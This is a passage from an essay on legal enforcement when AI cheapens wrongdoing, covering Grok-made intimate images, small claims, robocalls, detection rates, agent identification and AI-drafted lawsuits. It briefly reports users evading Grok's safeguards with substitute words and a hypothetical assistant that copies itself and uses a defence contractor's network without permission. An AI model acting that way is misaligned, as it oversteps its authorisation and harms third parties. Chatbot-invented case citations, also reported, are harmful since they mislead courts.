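Comparing "millions" with "3%" doesn't show how well the restrictions worked, because the first is an estimated total from the weeks around the peak and the second is a share of public image requests after it. No comparable sample exists from before January, and neither figure covers images that people made with Grok in private. The 3% does show that abuse continued steadily despite a paywall and technical limits. In a separate audit of 43 incidents, Lefkowitz found that users got round the safeguards with substitute words.

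Much of this material may also fall outside the Act. Sixty per cent of the confirmed requests asked for more revealing clothing, and 54% for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit. Only 42% asked Grok to remove clothes or show more of the body. A court might not consider a picture of a woman in a bunny suit intimate, even if she finds it humiliating.

It is also unclear who published the picture. The user typed the request, but Grok's account posted the result. A prosecutor would have to argue that typing the request amounts to knowingly publishing the picture. State laws have a similar gap. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 of them and notes that several make it a crime to create such images without clearly defining who counts as the creator, the user or the companies behind the tool.

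X, xAI and Grok's users have all come under legal pressure. The European Commission is investigating X, and its investigation doesn't depend on proving who made each picture. In the United States, several people are suing xAI over the images, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of Grok's users, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on the news site Techdirt. Police have also arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the national clearing house for such material. A platform that can see both the request and the account is well placed to supply the first two links in the chain, noticing the violation and identifying the violator.

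Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology. xAI has asked a court to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick, who thinks such apps deserve to be shunned, expects xAI to have the better argument because the law is so broad.

### Two ways to report the same kind of picture

The best evidence that platform penalties could work is an audit of X's reporting systems that Qiwei and colleagues ran in 2024, before the Act. According to Fontana and colleagues, X quickly removed the images reported for copyright infringement, but all the images reported as non-consensual nudity were still online three weeks later.

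X was clearly able to remove pictures quickly, but copyright notices and intimate-image reports went through different processes. X also risked statutory damages if it ignored a copyright notice, while no federal law then required it to act on an intimate-image report. The most natural interpretation is that platforms respond to the complaints that can cost them money.

Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Copyright notices follow a standard form that staff and software have processed for decades, while moderators reviewing a report of non-consensual nudity have to judge consent. The audit also covered only one platform. Still, differences in paperwork seem unlikely to explain why copyright reports led to fast removal and nudity reports led to none.

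The Act makes ignoring removal requests a financial risk for a company like X. Suppose reviewing and acting on a request costs $20. Ignoring it saves $20 but risks a $53,088 penalty, so complying is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds about 1 in 2,650. A platform makes this choice thousands of times, so even a small risk per request adds up.

As with other removal deadlines, the penalty also gives platforms a reason to take down lawful images. Cole notes that advocates for online speech objected to the 48-hour limit for this reason and warned that people could misuse it to censor others.

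Some of the adjustment is visible in the advice companies are getting. Orrick tells clients to go beyond the Act's requirements by blocking and removing intimate images before anyone reports them, and by considering software that recognises altered copies as well as identical ones.

### The FTC's opening months

The FTC began by writing to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the deadline. When the duty took effect eight days later, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that appeared not to be complying. It did not name the companies or formally find that they had broken the law.

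This resembles the targeted warnings that Kleiman and Kilmer recommend, and it suits platforms much better than users, since a list of the large platforms would fit on a single page. But the FTC would have to punish a platform promptly if a warning failed.

No FTC case against a platform under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. In September the agency was still explaining how to complain, in FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a session for librarians, FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). The number of complaints and the share that led to removal don't seem to be public either.

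The lack of cases could mean that the large platforms are complying, so there is nobody to punish. It could equally mean that the FTC is slow, or that few victims know the website exists. Repeating the 2024 audit on X would help distinguish these explanations. If intimate-image reports now bring removal within two days, the threat of punishment is working even without a case. If they don't, companies will presumably notice that they haven't been punished.

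Faster action by the FTC may not matter much for the forums in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study. Website B already seems to honour most removal requests. 4chan has instructions for submitting one, but its threads usually vanish within days, often before anybody could process a request. Website A, which had the clearest growth of the three, offers no way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tried to fine 4chan, which is outside its borders, and 4chan is contesting the action.

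## Small claims, uncollected judgments and robocalls

Victims can use the Take It Down Act without suing, because a platform has to act on their request and the FTC can penalise it for refusing. Most small harms have no similar remedy. Someone who pays $400 to a fake online shop, or finds a business using their photograph without permission, has to bring a claim, win it and then collect the money. Few victims start this process, and many who win never collect.

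### Most legal problems never reach a lawyer

Low-income Americans sought legal help for only 25% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them over a year, according to *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help* by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. They sought help most often with wills and estates (41%) and with family and safety (33%). They were also more likely to seek help when a problem was obviously legal, such as one involving court papers. Somebody cheated by a fake shop may put it down to bad luck, and so stop at the stage that Felstiner, Abel and Sarat call blaming.

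Cost keeps many low-income Americans from seeking legal help. Of those who did not seek help with at least one legal problem, 46% gave cost as a reason, and 53% of all low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford, according to Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). In a broader poll of more than 2,000 adults, described in Legal Services Corporation's *Harris Poll*, 59% of those with a recent civil legal matter had not sought an attorney's help. More than half of Americans wrongly thought they had a right to an attorney in a civil case.

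People also often have several legal problems at once. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) describes a survey in which being arrested or experiencing domestic violence best predicted whether someone also had problems with work, family or debt. Someone dealing with several of these problems is unlikely to spend a week pursuing a $400 claim.

These surveys measure how often people seek legal help, not how often they sue. People can file a small claim without a lawyer, but many who see a lawyer never sue, and most people wouldn't consult one over $400. If people seek help for a quarter of serious problems, 5% seems a reasonable guess for the share of $400 losses that lead to a court claim.

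### What a $400 loss is worth in court

Suppose a victim who lost $400 has an 80% chance of winning in small claims court and, after winning, a 40% chance of collecting. The claim is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × $400 = $128 on average. Filing costs $75, and the victim spends ten hours gathering evidence, delivering the papers, attending the hearing and chasing payment. That leaves $53, or $5.30 an hour. For a victim who values their time at $20 an hour, filing makes sense only if the loss is more than about $860.

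If 5% of victims file anyway, the wrongdoer expects to pay 5% of $128, or $6.40, per act. In Becker's terms, f is $400 and p is 1.6%. A fraudster who takes $400 from each victim keeps more than 98% of it. The table shows what would happen if one step worked perfectly and the others stayed the same.

| What changes | Average recovery for a victim who files | Expected sanction per act |
|---|---|---|
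| Nothing | $128 | $6.40 |
| Everyone who files wins | $160 | $8 |
| Everyone who wins collects | $320 | $16 |
| Every victim files | $128 | $128 |

The expected sanction shrinks most, by far, at the filing stage, because most victims never file. But people decide whether to file partly by whether they expect to be paid, so better collection would make more losing defendants pay and also lead more victims to file. If every winner collected, a claim would pay $24.50 an hour after the fee. If that persuaded 20% of victims to file, the expected sanction would be $64, ten times the original figure.

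The calculation leaves out wrongdoers who pay when a victim complains or threatens to sue. A shop with a reputation to protect often does, but an anonymous seller has little reason to pay if they know that a lawsuit would earn the victim $5.30 an hour.

### Courts full of creditors

Courts handle many small claims. In the last three months of 2025, the county courts of England and Wales received 191,000 money claims for less than £500, about half of all their money claims, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

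Many of these claims appear to come from organisations that file in bulk. Registry Trust's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Statistics Book* (2026) counts 6,486 new consumer judgments in one quarter for exactly £283. Five amounts accounted for 32% of the judgments against businesses. A lender already has the customer's name, address and signed contract, and can use the same staff and software for thousands of nearly identical claims. Someone who loses $400 to a fake shop, by contrast, has to learn the procedure for a single case and may not know whom to sue.

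American courts show a similar pattern. In a sample of more than 900,000 civil cases that state courts closed in 2012–13, 25% were debt collection, 19% were landlord-tenant disputes and 16% were small claims, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Caseload Highlights*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reports that nearly all plaintiffs in debt cases have lawyers, but fewer than 10% of defendants do.

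Most of these defendants never respond, and the court then enters a default judgment for the plaintiff without a trial. According to Pew, more than 70% of debt cases end this way. In England and Wales, 93% of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025 were default judgments. The courts received 1.94 million claims that year and held 54,000 trials, or about one for every 36 claims.

Default judgments let courts process far more claims than they could hear, but they don't help when defendants contest claims. County courts received a record 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Law Gazette (2026) reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims, up 15%, while the number of trials fell by 10% to 12,000. Small claims that went to trial took 41 weeks to get there. A wrongdoer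 can therefore often delay a judgment for most of a year by filing a defence.

### Judgments that nobody pays

A court that orders a defendant to pay does not usually collect the money. If the defendant ignores the order, the winner has to make a new request to seize goods or take money from wages or a bank account. The winner also has to know where the defendant works or banks.

The evidence on how often winners collect varies widely:

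- Bonner and Metzen (1993), in *Probabilities of Small Claims Judgment Satisfaction and Factors Influencing Success*, found that winners in the small claims court of Boone County, Missouri, collected half of their claims in full. Success depended more on the size of the judgment and on the defendant than on anything about the plaintiff.
- Journalists at the Utah broadcaster KSL reviewed 4,402 open judgments from seven courts and found that 79% were unpaid. The unpaid judgments averaged about $9,100, compared with about $2,400 for those that losers had paid in full.
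- In the British Isles, the nonprofit Registry Trust keeps the official registers of court judgments. At the end of 2025 they held 5.4 million judgments worth £13 billion, and 88.2% were marked as unpaid.

The British figure overstates the problem. Courts remove a judgment from the register if the debtor pays within a month, as Registry Trust's *Q1 2025 Statistics Book* (2025) notes, so the figure leaves out the debtors who pay fastest. Removals equal roughly a tenth of new judgments. Even if every removal were due to prompt payment, only about a fifth of judgments would count as paid.

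The 40% chance of collecting in the worked example is therefore fairly generous. At the Utah rate of 21%, the victim's claim is worth $67, less than the filing fee.

Spending more on collection doesn't help much when the judgment is small. *Small Claims Judgment Collection on a Budget*, from the legal-guide publisher Nolo, recommends steps that cost $300 to $600. If spending an extra $300 made collection certain, the victim would have an 80% chance of clearing $100. After the $75 fee, the average gain would be $5 for more than ten hours' work.

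Creditors in England and Wales seem to have reached similar conclusions. In 2025 they obtained 134,000 warrants of control, which send bailiffs to seize a debtor's goods, about one for every nine judgments. That was 37% fewer than in 2024, although judgments rose by 10%. The Ministry of Justice attributes much of the change to a few bulk users, who have six years to enforce a judgment and may request warrants later.

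In *Enforcement* (2025), the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, called enforcement "a seriously weak aspect" of the civil courts, as a judge had a decade earlier. It blamed underfunding for delays in hearings, orders and visits by bailiffs. It also wanted the government to bring into force part of a 2007 law that would let creditors get information about a debtor's finances from government departments. But it also noted that more people in steady work were struggling with debts. Many people who don't pay a judgment are too poor to do so, and tougher collection would fall on them as well as on fraudsters.

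### A tribunal built for small claims

The United States has tried to make small copyright claims much easier to bring. The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal inside the US Copyright Office, opened in June 2022 to hear disputes over up to $30,000. Its proceedings are entirely online, its officers are copyright specialists, and two-thirds of claimants represent themselves. In principle, it suits a photographer whose picture was used in an advertisement without permission.

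By March 2026 people had filed 1,920 claims. Copyright Claims Board's *Key Statistics* (2026) gives the outcomes below, which cover about 1,580 of them.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed at the first review | 787 | 50% |
| Dismissed because the claimant didn't prove delivery of the papers | 272 | 17% |
| Respondent opted out | 168 | 11% |
| Settled | 155 | 10% |
| Withdrawn, possibly after a settlement | 154 | 10% |
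| Final decision | 47 | 3% |

Half of these claims to the Copyright Claims Board failed before the respondent had to do anything. According to the law firm Bricker's article *What Does the Report Card from the Copyright Claims Board Tell Us?*, common reasons include a missing copyright registration, a dispute outside the Board's powers and a respondent in another country. Many of the remaining claimants failed to deliver the papers properly.

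Respondents can also opt out within 60 days, and the claimant must then go to federal court or give up. Perlmutter (2026), the head of the Copyright Office, told the Senate that around 30% of respondents opt out. The figure in the table is lower, at 11%, because many claims end before the respondent has the chance. Several groups told the Office that the Constitution requires this choice, but it also lets deliberate infringers leave the proceeding without paying anything.

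The few claimants who get a decision from the Copyright Claims Board have waited an average of 518 days, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026). Contested cases took 615 days. Awards averaged $3,598 and ranged from $750 to $11,000, according to Law360's *Copyright Claims Board Called Successful Despite Delays*. Bricker reports that nearly 72% of decisions included damages, which implies total awards of about $110,000 by the end of 2025, or roughly $65 per claim filed.

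If the loser doesn't pay, the winner has to ask a federal court to confirm the award and then collect it. By early 2026, winners in only three cases had done so. The Copyright Office acknowledges that many winners may decide it isn't worth the effort.

The Copyright Office still considers the Board a success, and the settlements give that view some support. At least 155 claims settled, more than three times the number of decisions. Lawyers and trade groups also told the Office that infringers who used to ignore letters now reply because they believe the threat of a claim. If so, the Board deters some people who never appear in its statistics, though nobody has measured how many.

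The Board allows each claimant only 30 cases in any 12 months, to discourage people from filing abusive claims for quick settlements. This also limits what the Board can do about mass copying. A photographer who finds 500 unauthorised copies of their work online would need almost 17 years to bring a separate case over each, but could send takedown notices for all of them without any such limit.

The Board also gives uploaders a cheaper way to contest takedown notices. By the end of 2025, 301 claims had alleged a false statement in a takedown notice or in a reply to one.

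### Larger awards and combined claims

Statutory damages make more claims worth filing. If the law awarded $1,500 for the $400 loss, a claim would be worth $480 on average, or about $40 an hour after the fee. If 20% of victims then filed, the wrongdoer would expect to pay $96 per act instead of $6.40. The larger award increases f directly, and it increases p by leading more victims to file. Statutory damages also help when the harm is a nuisance or an embarrassment, because victims don't have to prove the exact loss.

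But victims still have to find the wrongdoer and collect the award, and judgment-proof defendants ignore large awards as they do small ones. Statutory damages can also ruin a firm that breaks a technical rule many times without doing much harm. A business that sent 100,000 messages after misreading a consent form could owe $150 million at $1,500 per message.

In a class action, a few victims sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Suppose one company takes $400 from each of 100,000 customers. No single customer's case is worth a lawyer's time, but together they have lost $40 million, and a firm that takes a quarter of the award could earn $10 million. If the lawyers have a 50% chance of winning and the company can pay, the company's expected sanction is $200 per act. The lawyers' share comes out of the victims' award, so it doesn't reduce what the company pays.

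Companies often settle class actions for much less than the full loss. If a settlement pays only those who send in a form and lets the company keep the rest, the sanction shrinks further. A court also has to find that the victims' cases have enough in common, which is difficult when each person's consent is in dispute. A class action also needs one defendant who harmed many people, so it wouldn't work against hundreds of users who each made one picture of a different person.

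Many companies avoid class actions with terms of service that make customers take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. Some law firms have responded with mass arbitration, in which thousands of customers file separate claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the arbitrator's fees. If its share is $1,500 a case, 10,000 claims cost it $15 million before an arbitrator rules on any of them.

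Mass arbitration can force a settlement over claims too small to bring alone, but the pressure comes from the arbitration fees, so weak claims create nearly as much pressure as strong ones. Companies have responded by rewriting their terms so that arbitrators hear similar claims in batches. Mass arbitration also depends on a contract between the victim and the company, and a person whose face appears in an AI-made image may never have used the service that produced it.

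A public agency can sue on behalf of everyone without waiting for a victim to file. It can demand records and ask a court to stop the conduct as well as punish it. Victims only have to complain, and AI tools that draft complaints and claims may make that easier. But the agency has limited staff and still has to collect what it wins. Both are serious problems in robocall enforcement.

### Robocalls and the largest penalties on paper

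A robocall is a phone call that plays an artificial or recorded voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most such calls to people who haven't agreed to them. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Internet calling later made calls so cheap that a small business could place millions.

The liability looks more than sufficient to deter robocalls. At $500 per call, a million calls create a potential liability of $500 million. Suppose a call costs a tenth of a cent and brings in one cent on average. The net gain is 0.9 cents, so calling becomes unprofitable if the caller pays the $500 award for one call in 55,000.

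A small robocaller doesn't have $500 million. If the caller has $50,000, a court can collect no more than that, however many calls there were. Ten million calls earn $90,000, so even a caller certain to lose everything afterwards would gain by making the calls and spending the profit first. Raising the award to $1,500 doesn't increase what this caller can lose. Many recipients can't sue at all because the caller has faked the number on their screen.

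Federal agencies have therefore done much of the enforcing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, can fine robocallers, and the FTC can sue telemarketers. Their record on collecting has been dismal:

- By 2019, federal penalties for robocalls and for calls to people on the National Do Not Call Registry had reached $1.5 billion since 2004. The government had collected about $121 million, or 8%, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, which relays an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*.
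- The FCC fined callers $208 million over about four years and collected $6,790, as Harton (2019) reported from the same investigation. That is about $1 for every $30,000.
- In 2024 the FCC imposed one fine, of $6 million, and neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money for violations of the robocall law, according to FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

The FCC can't force anyone to pay, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department. Its report lists ten such referrals, the oldest from August 2018. An FCC spokesman told the *Journal* that many of the targets were individuals and small operations.

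In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose fines but held that anyone facing collection must have the option of a jury trial, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). A caller who refuses to pay can therefore make government lawyers spend time on a trial even though the money may be gone.

The FTC has done better in recent years. Violators have paid nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call Registry opened, according to Orrick (2026). That total covers live telemarketing as well as robocalls, and established companies that want to stay in business are easier to collect from.

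### AI voices and a fine that came too late

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls, which displayed the phone number of an uninvolved local political figure.

The FCC ruled unanimously the next month that the 1991 Act's ban on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices. That decision ruled out the argument that a voice generated anew for each call is neither artificial nor prerecorded as Congress meant those words. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI.

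The ruling settled what the law forbids but didn't make callers easier to find or collect from. Investigators quickly identified Kramer as the man responsible. The FCC proposed the $6 million fine in May and imposed it in September. Because he hadn't paid, it referred the fine to the Justice Department in December, almost a year after the primary.

Fraudsters used to have to pay a person to answer a victim's questions, and those wages limited the number of live calls they could make. Software that can hold a conversation removes much of this cost, so AI may increase fraud by live conversation more than fraud by recorded calls, which were already almost free.

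### Making phone companies answer for the calls

Every robocall has to pass through phone companies, which are much easier to find than callers and have a business to lose. Congress and the FCC have placed increasing duties on these companies. They must now use a system of digital signatures that helps show whether a caller is entitled to the number displayed. They must also describe their measures against robocalls in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which FCC (2025) calls a key tool for checking compliance.

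Since February 2026, the standard fine for a false entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database has been $10,000, and a company that fails to update its entry within ten business days of a change faces a $1,000 fine, according to Lerman Senter's *Enhanced Forfeitures for Robocall Mitigation Database Violations to Take Effect*. In April, the FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) proposed further requirements for phone companies to know who their customers are.

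The same month, the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam, a company that brings foreign calls into the US network. According to Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026), the FCC accuses Voxbeam of accepting calls from Axfone, a foreign provider missing from the database. That is far easier to prove than a case against an overseas caller. The FCC doesn't have to identify whoever recorded the message, and Voxbeam could have checked the database before connecting the calls. Lingo Telecom, the carrier in Kramer's case, settled within three months of the FCC proposing a $2 million fine against it, while Kramer didn't pay.

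Complaint data suggest some improvement. The FCC counts a complaint more than once if it alleges several kinds of violation, so the columns below overlap.

| Year | Automated or recorded calls and junk faxes | Calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | Fake caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
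| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Complaints about fake caller ID fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024, as one would expect if the digital signatures were working. The FTC receives far more complaints, with 2.6 million about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year. Those about robocalls remain well below their 2017 peak, a decline the FTC attributes to its cases against internet-calling providers and suppliers of dialling software.

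However, complaints are a poor measure of the number of robocalls, because call-blocking software stops many calls before anyone hears them and people who have given up on complaining aren't counted. Several things changed while complaints were falling, so it's unclear how much carrier liability contributed. The fall also hasn't been steady. Complaints to the FCC about calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list rose by 26% in 2024, and the FTC reported another increase in its own Do Not Call complaints the following year.

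## When AI also makes enforcement cheaper

Enforcers and victims can automate too, as they do with the call-blocking software that stops many robocalls. AI can search for violations, draft a victim's claim and help a court read it, so the cost of enforcing the law may fall along with the cost of breaking it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that cheap violations will overwhelm liability.

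Once enforcers are working at capacity, p equals K / V, so cheaper enforcement keeps p from falling only if capacity grows at least as fast as violations. Even a steady p may be too low to deter violations. When the cost of the image seller's act fell from $50 to $1, p had to rise from 1% to more than 5.4% to deter the seller again.

The slowest stage of enforcement limits how many violations can be sanctioned. Suppose violations rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a month. AI lets enforcers notice 100 times as many violations, and victims file 20 times as many claims, but the courts only go from deciding 200 cases a month to 400. Even if every case ends in a sanction, the chance that a violation is sanctioned, p, falls from 2% to 0.4%.

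### Detection and false alarms

AI can inspect far more material than people can, but most of it is lawful, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million new posts are unlawful, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9,500 unlawful posts and 19,800 lawful ones, so only about 32% of its flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that are unlawful. The table uses the same detector throughout.

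| Unlawful posts per million | Posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 113,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 29,300 | 32% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 20,930 | 5% |

If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, 29,300 flags take about 980 hours, or six months of one full-time job. If 1% of posts are unlawful, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of lawful posts for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Adding a second detector of the same quality would also help. If the two made mistakes independently, 96% of the posts that both flagged would be unlawful. But two programs trained on similar material will often misjudge the same posts.

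The table implies that enforcers waste less time on false alarms as a violation becomes more common, so a surge that overloads a court also makes detection somewhat more efficient. In the Grok study, a researcher confirmed 58% of the cases that an AI model had flagged.

That error rate is tolerable for moderation but too high for a court. If an agency issued a fine for each of the 29,300 flags, it would punish two innocent people for each guilty one, which would also give people less reason to obey the law.

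A detector that is accurate on one kind of material may be less accurate on another. Researchers have used court documents to test software that identifies AI-written text, though that is a different task from identifying unlawful posts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged only one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those filed in early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of California complaints, depending on its settings.

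Violators can also keep trying. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, a violator needs 20 attempts on average to get one post through. At $1 an attempt, the filter raises the act cost to $20, which is still less than the $50 of work that the AI tool removed. A violator who learns from each refusal will pay less. A platform can raise the cost again by closing accounts after a few refusals.

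### Tracing an agent to a person

After finding a violation, an enforcer has to identify who is responsible. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, can make this harder by putting many layers of software between a person and an act. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents knock on the user's door because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

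AI agents are hard to trace because they have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge or vanish. What looks like one agent may be many copies of several companies' models. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of monitoring and disciplining human agents may not work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an action to a responsible human, much as banks must establish who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out a lasting agent with stable goals, so that a sanction can fall on the agent itself. For both, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate,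 and the law would disregard any action without one. An enforcer could use the certificate to find the human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its agents need, so paying damages would set back their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go broke and the survivors to respond sensibly to liability. This is plausible for agents that protect their resources, but not all agents do. In the simulated society described earlier, sanctions had no effect on an agent instructed to create conflict.

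Thin identification seems more useful in the near term, and harder to evade than a username. But fraudsters have a strong incentive to run unregistered agents, so registration would help only if banks, websites and computing providers refused to deal with agents that lacked a certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates. The registry would also have to verify owners' identities, since a fraudster could pay someone else to register as the owner and investigators still wouldn't know who was responsible. An A-corp with only $100 in the bank would also be as judgment-proof as a small robocaller.

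### More people suing without a lawyer

The evidence on claims is much better because American federal courts record who files without a lawyer. Shah and Levy counted civil cases with at least one self-represented party, excluding prisoners.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of federal civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
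| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Self-represented litigants filed 29,323 cases in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that in 89 districts, their share of cases stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022. The rise since then has been abrupt. It is concentrated in cases where drafting is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is nearly absent from patent and securities fraud cases.

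AI may not be the only cause of the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Debt is a poor explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 per year before the chatbots to 3,896 in 2025, while cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one nearly doubled. The agencies' retreat may well have added to the numbers in 2025, but it came too late to explain the rise in 2024.

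Filing more claims has not made the typical claim more successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored self-represented complaints for signs of AI drafting, such as very even sentence lengths. Among finished cases that didn't use a court's standard form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often. The score probably misses people who used AI carefully and rewrote the result, so these figures may understate how much AI helps.

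The number of defendants who have to give something up matters more for deterrence. Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900 among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, while the mix of outcomes stayed about the same. A settlement doesn't always involve money, but this is the best evidence so far that cheap drafting increases the pressure on defendants.

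AI helps enforcement most when plaintiffs know whom to sue, have similar claims, and have no damages to collect, as in the federal district of Vermont. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their stalled applications. Online guides told them to draft the complaint with an AI tool and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

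A person who lost $400 to a fake shop has none of these advantages. Filing that claim was worth $53 after the fee, for ten hours' work. If AI cut the work to four hours, the victim would earn about $13 an hour, still less than the $20 an hour at which filing made sense. To reach that rate, the work would have to fall below 2 hours 40 minutes, including the hearing, which AI can't attend. If the share of victims who file nonetheless rose from 5% to 20%, the shop would expect to pay $25.60 per victim and would keep the rest of the $400.

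### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 1,200 cases of AI-made errors in court filings by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court ordered one Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that a database of rulings on improper AI use gained 52 entries in February 2026, compared with two a year earlier, and that courts have fined at least 24 self-represented people.

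These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of new cases, but they include only the errors that somebody caught. Judges and opposing lawyers also have to check citations that turn out to be genuine. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, New York magistrate judge Vera Scanlon describes seeing better pleadings from people without lawyers, but also a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that its cases didn't exist.

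### Will courts narrow the rights?

In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) predicted a boom in litigation and worried about how courts would react. The essay cites an estimate of 120 million unresolved legal problems a year in the United States. If a tenth of them became lawsuits, state courts would receive 12 million more cases a year. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, these courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022. Court administrators don't know whether AI contributed to the rise.

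Arbel argues that when lawsuits threaten to take more time than judges have, courts and legislatures adjust what he calls legal thermostats by raising fees, demanding more detail in complaints or narrowing the right itself. In the example of the $400 loss, the claim was worth $128 on average before the fee. Raising the court fee from $75 to $130 would make the claim not worth filing, however little the drafting cost. People who finally reached a court would have less to claim there.

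Arbel considers other responses, including waiting, banning or marking AI-written filings, and massively increasing funding. He prefers bringing AI into the courts to manage cases and assist judges, even though the tools make mistakes.

So far, the federal courts are coping better than this argument might suggest. Self-represented cases finish about as quickly as they did from 2015 to 2019, but they contain more to read. By mid-2025, the total number of filings, orders and notices that parties and judges added in the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above its earlier average in each court. Only Congress can add federal judges, so the strain may later lead to delays or stricter rules.

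Georgetown Law objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden. It points out that these people now lose a smaller share of their cases and settle more, and that companies file debt claims in bulk. The objection has merit because courts exist to hear valid claims, but judges still have no more hours in which to hear them.

Cheap drafting helps both sides of a lawsuit. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI will by default get consumers the outcomes they want at lower cost, partly because opposing parties in litigation respond to each other. Docket entries per case rose by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

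Lower trial costs can even prevent settlements. *AI and the law* (2024) sets out a model in which a plaintiff accepts any offer above the expected award minus the cost of a trial, while a defendant pays up to the expected award plus that cost. Suppose $10,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff expects a 60% chance of winning while the defendant thinks it is 45%. If a trial costs each side $3,000, they can settle for anything between $3,000 and $7,500. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the plaintiff wants at least $5,500 and the defendant will pay at most $5,000, so they go to trial and take up a judge's time. This doesn't yet show in the federal data, where the share of self-represented cases that settle has risen slightly.

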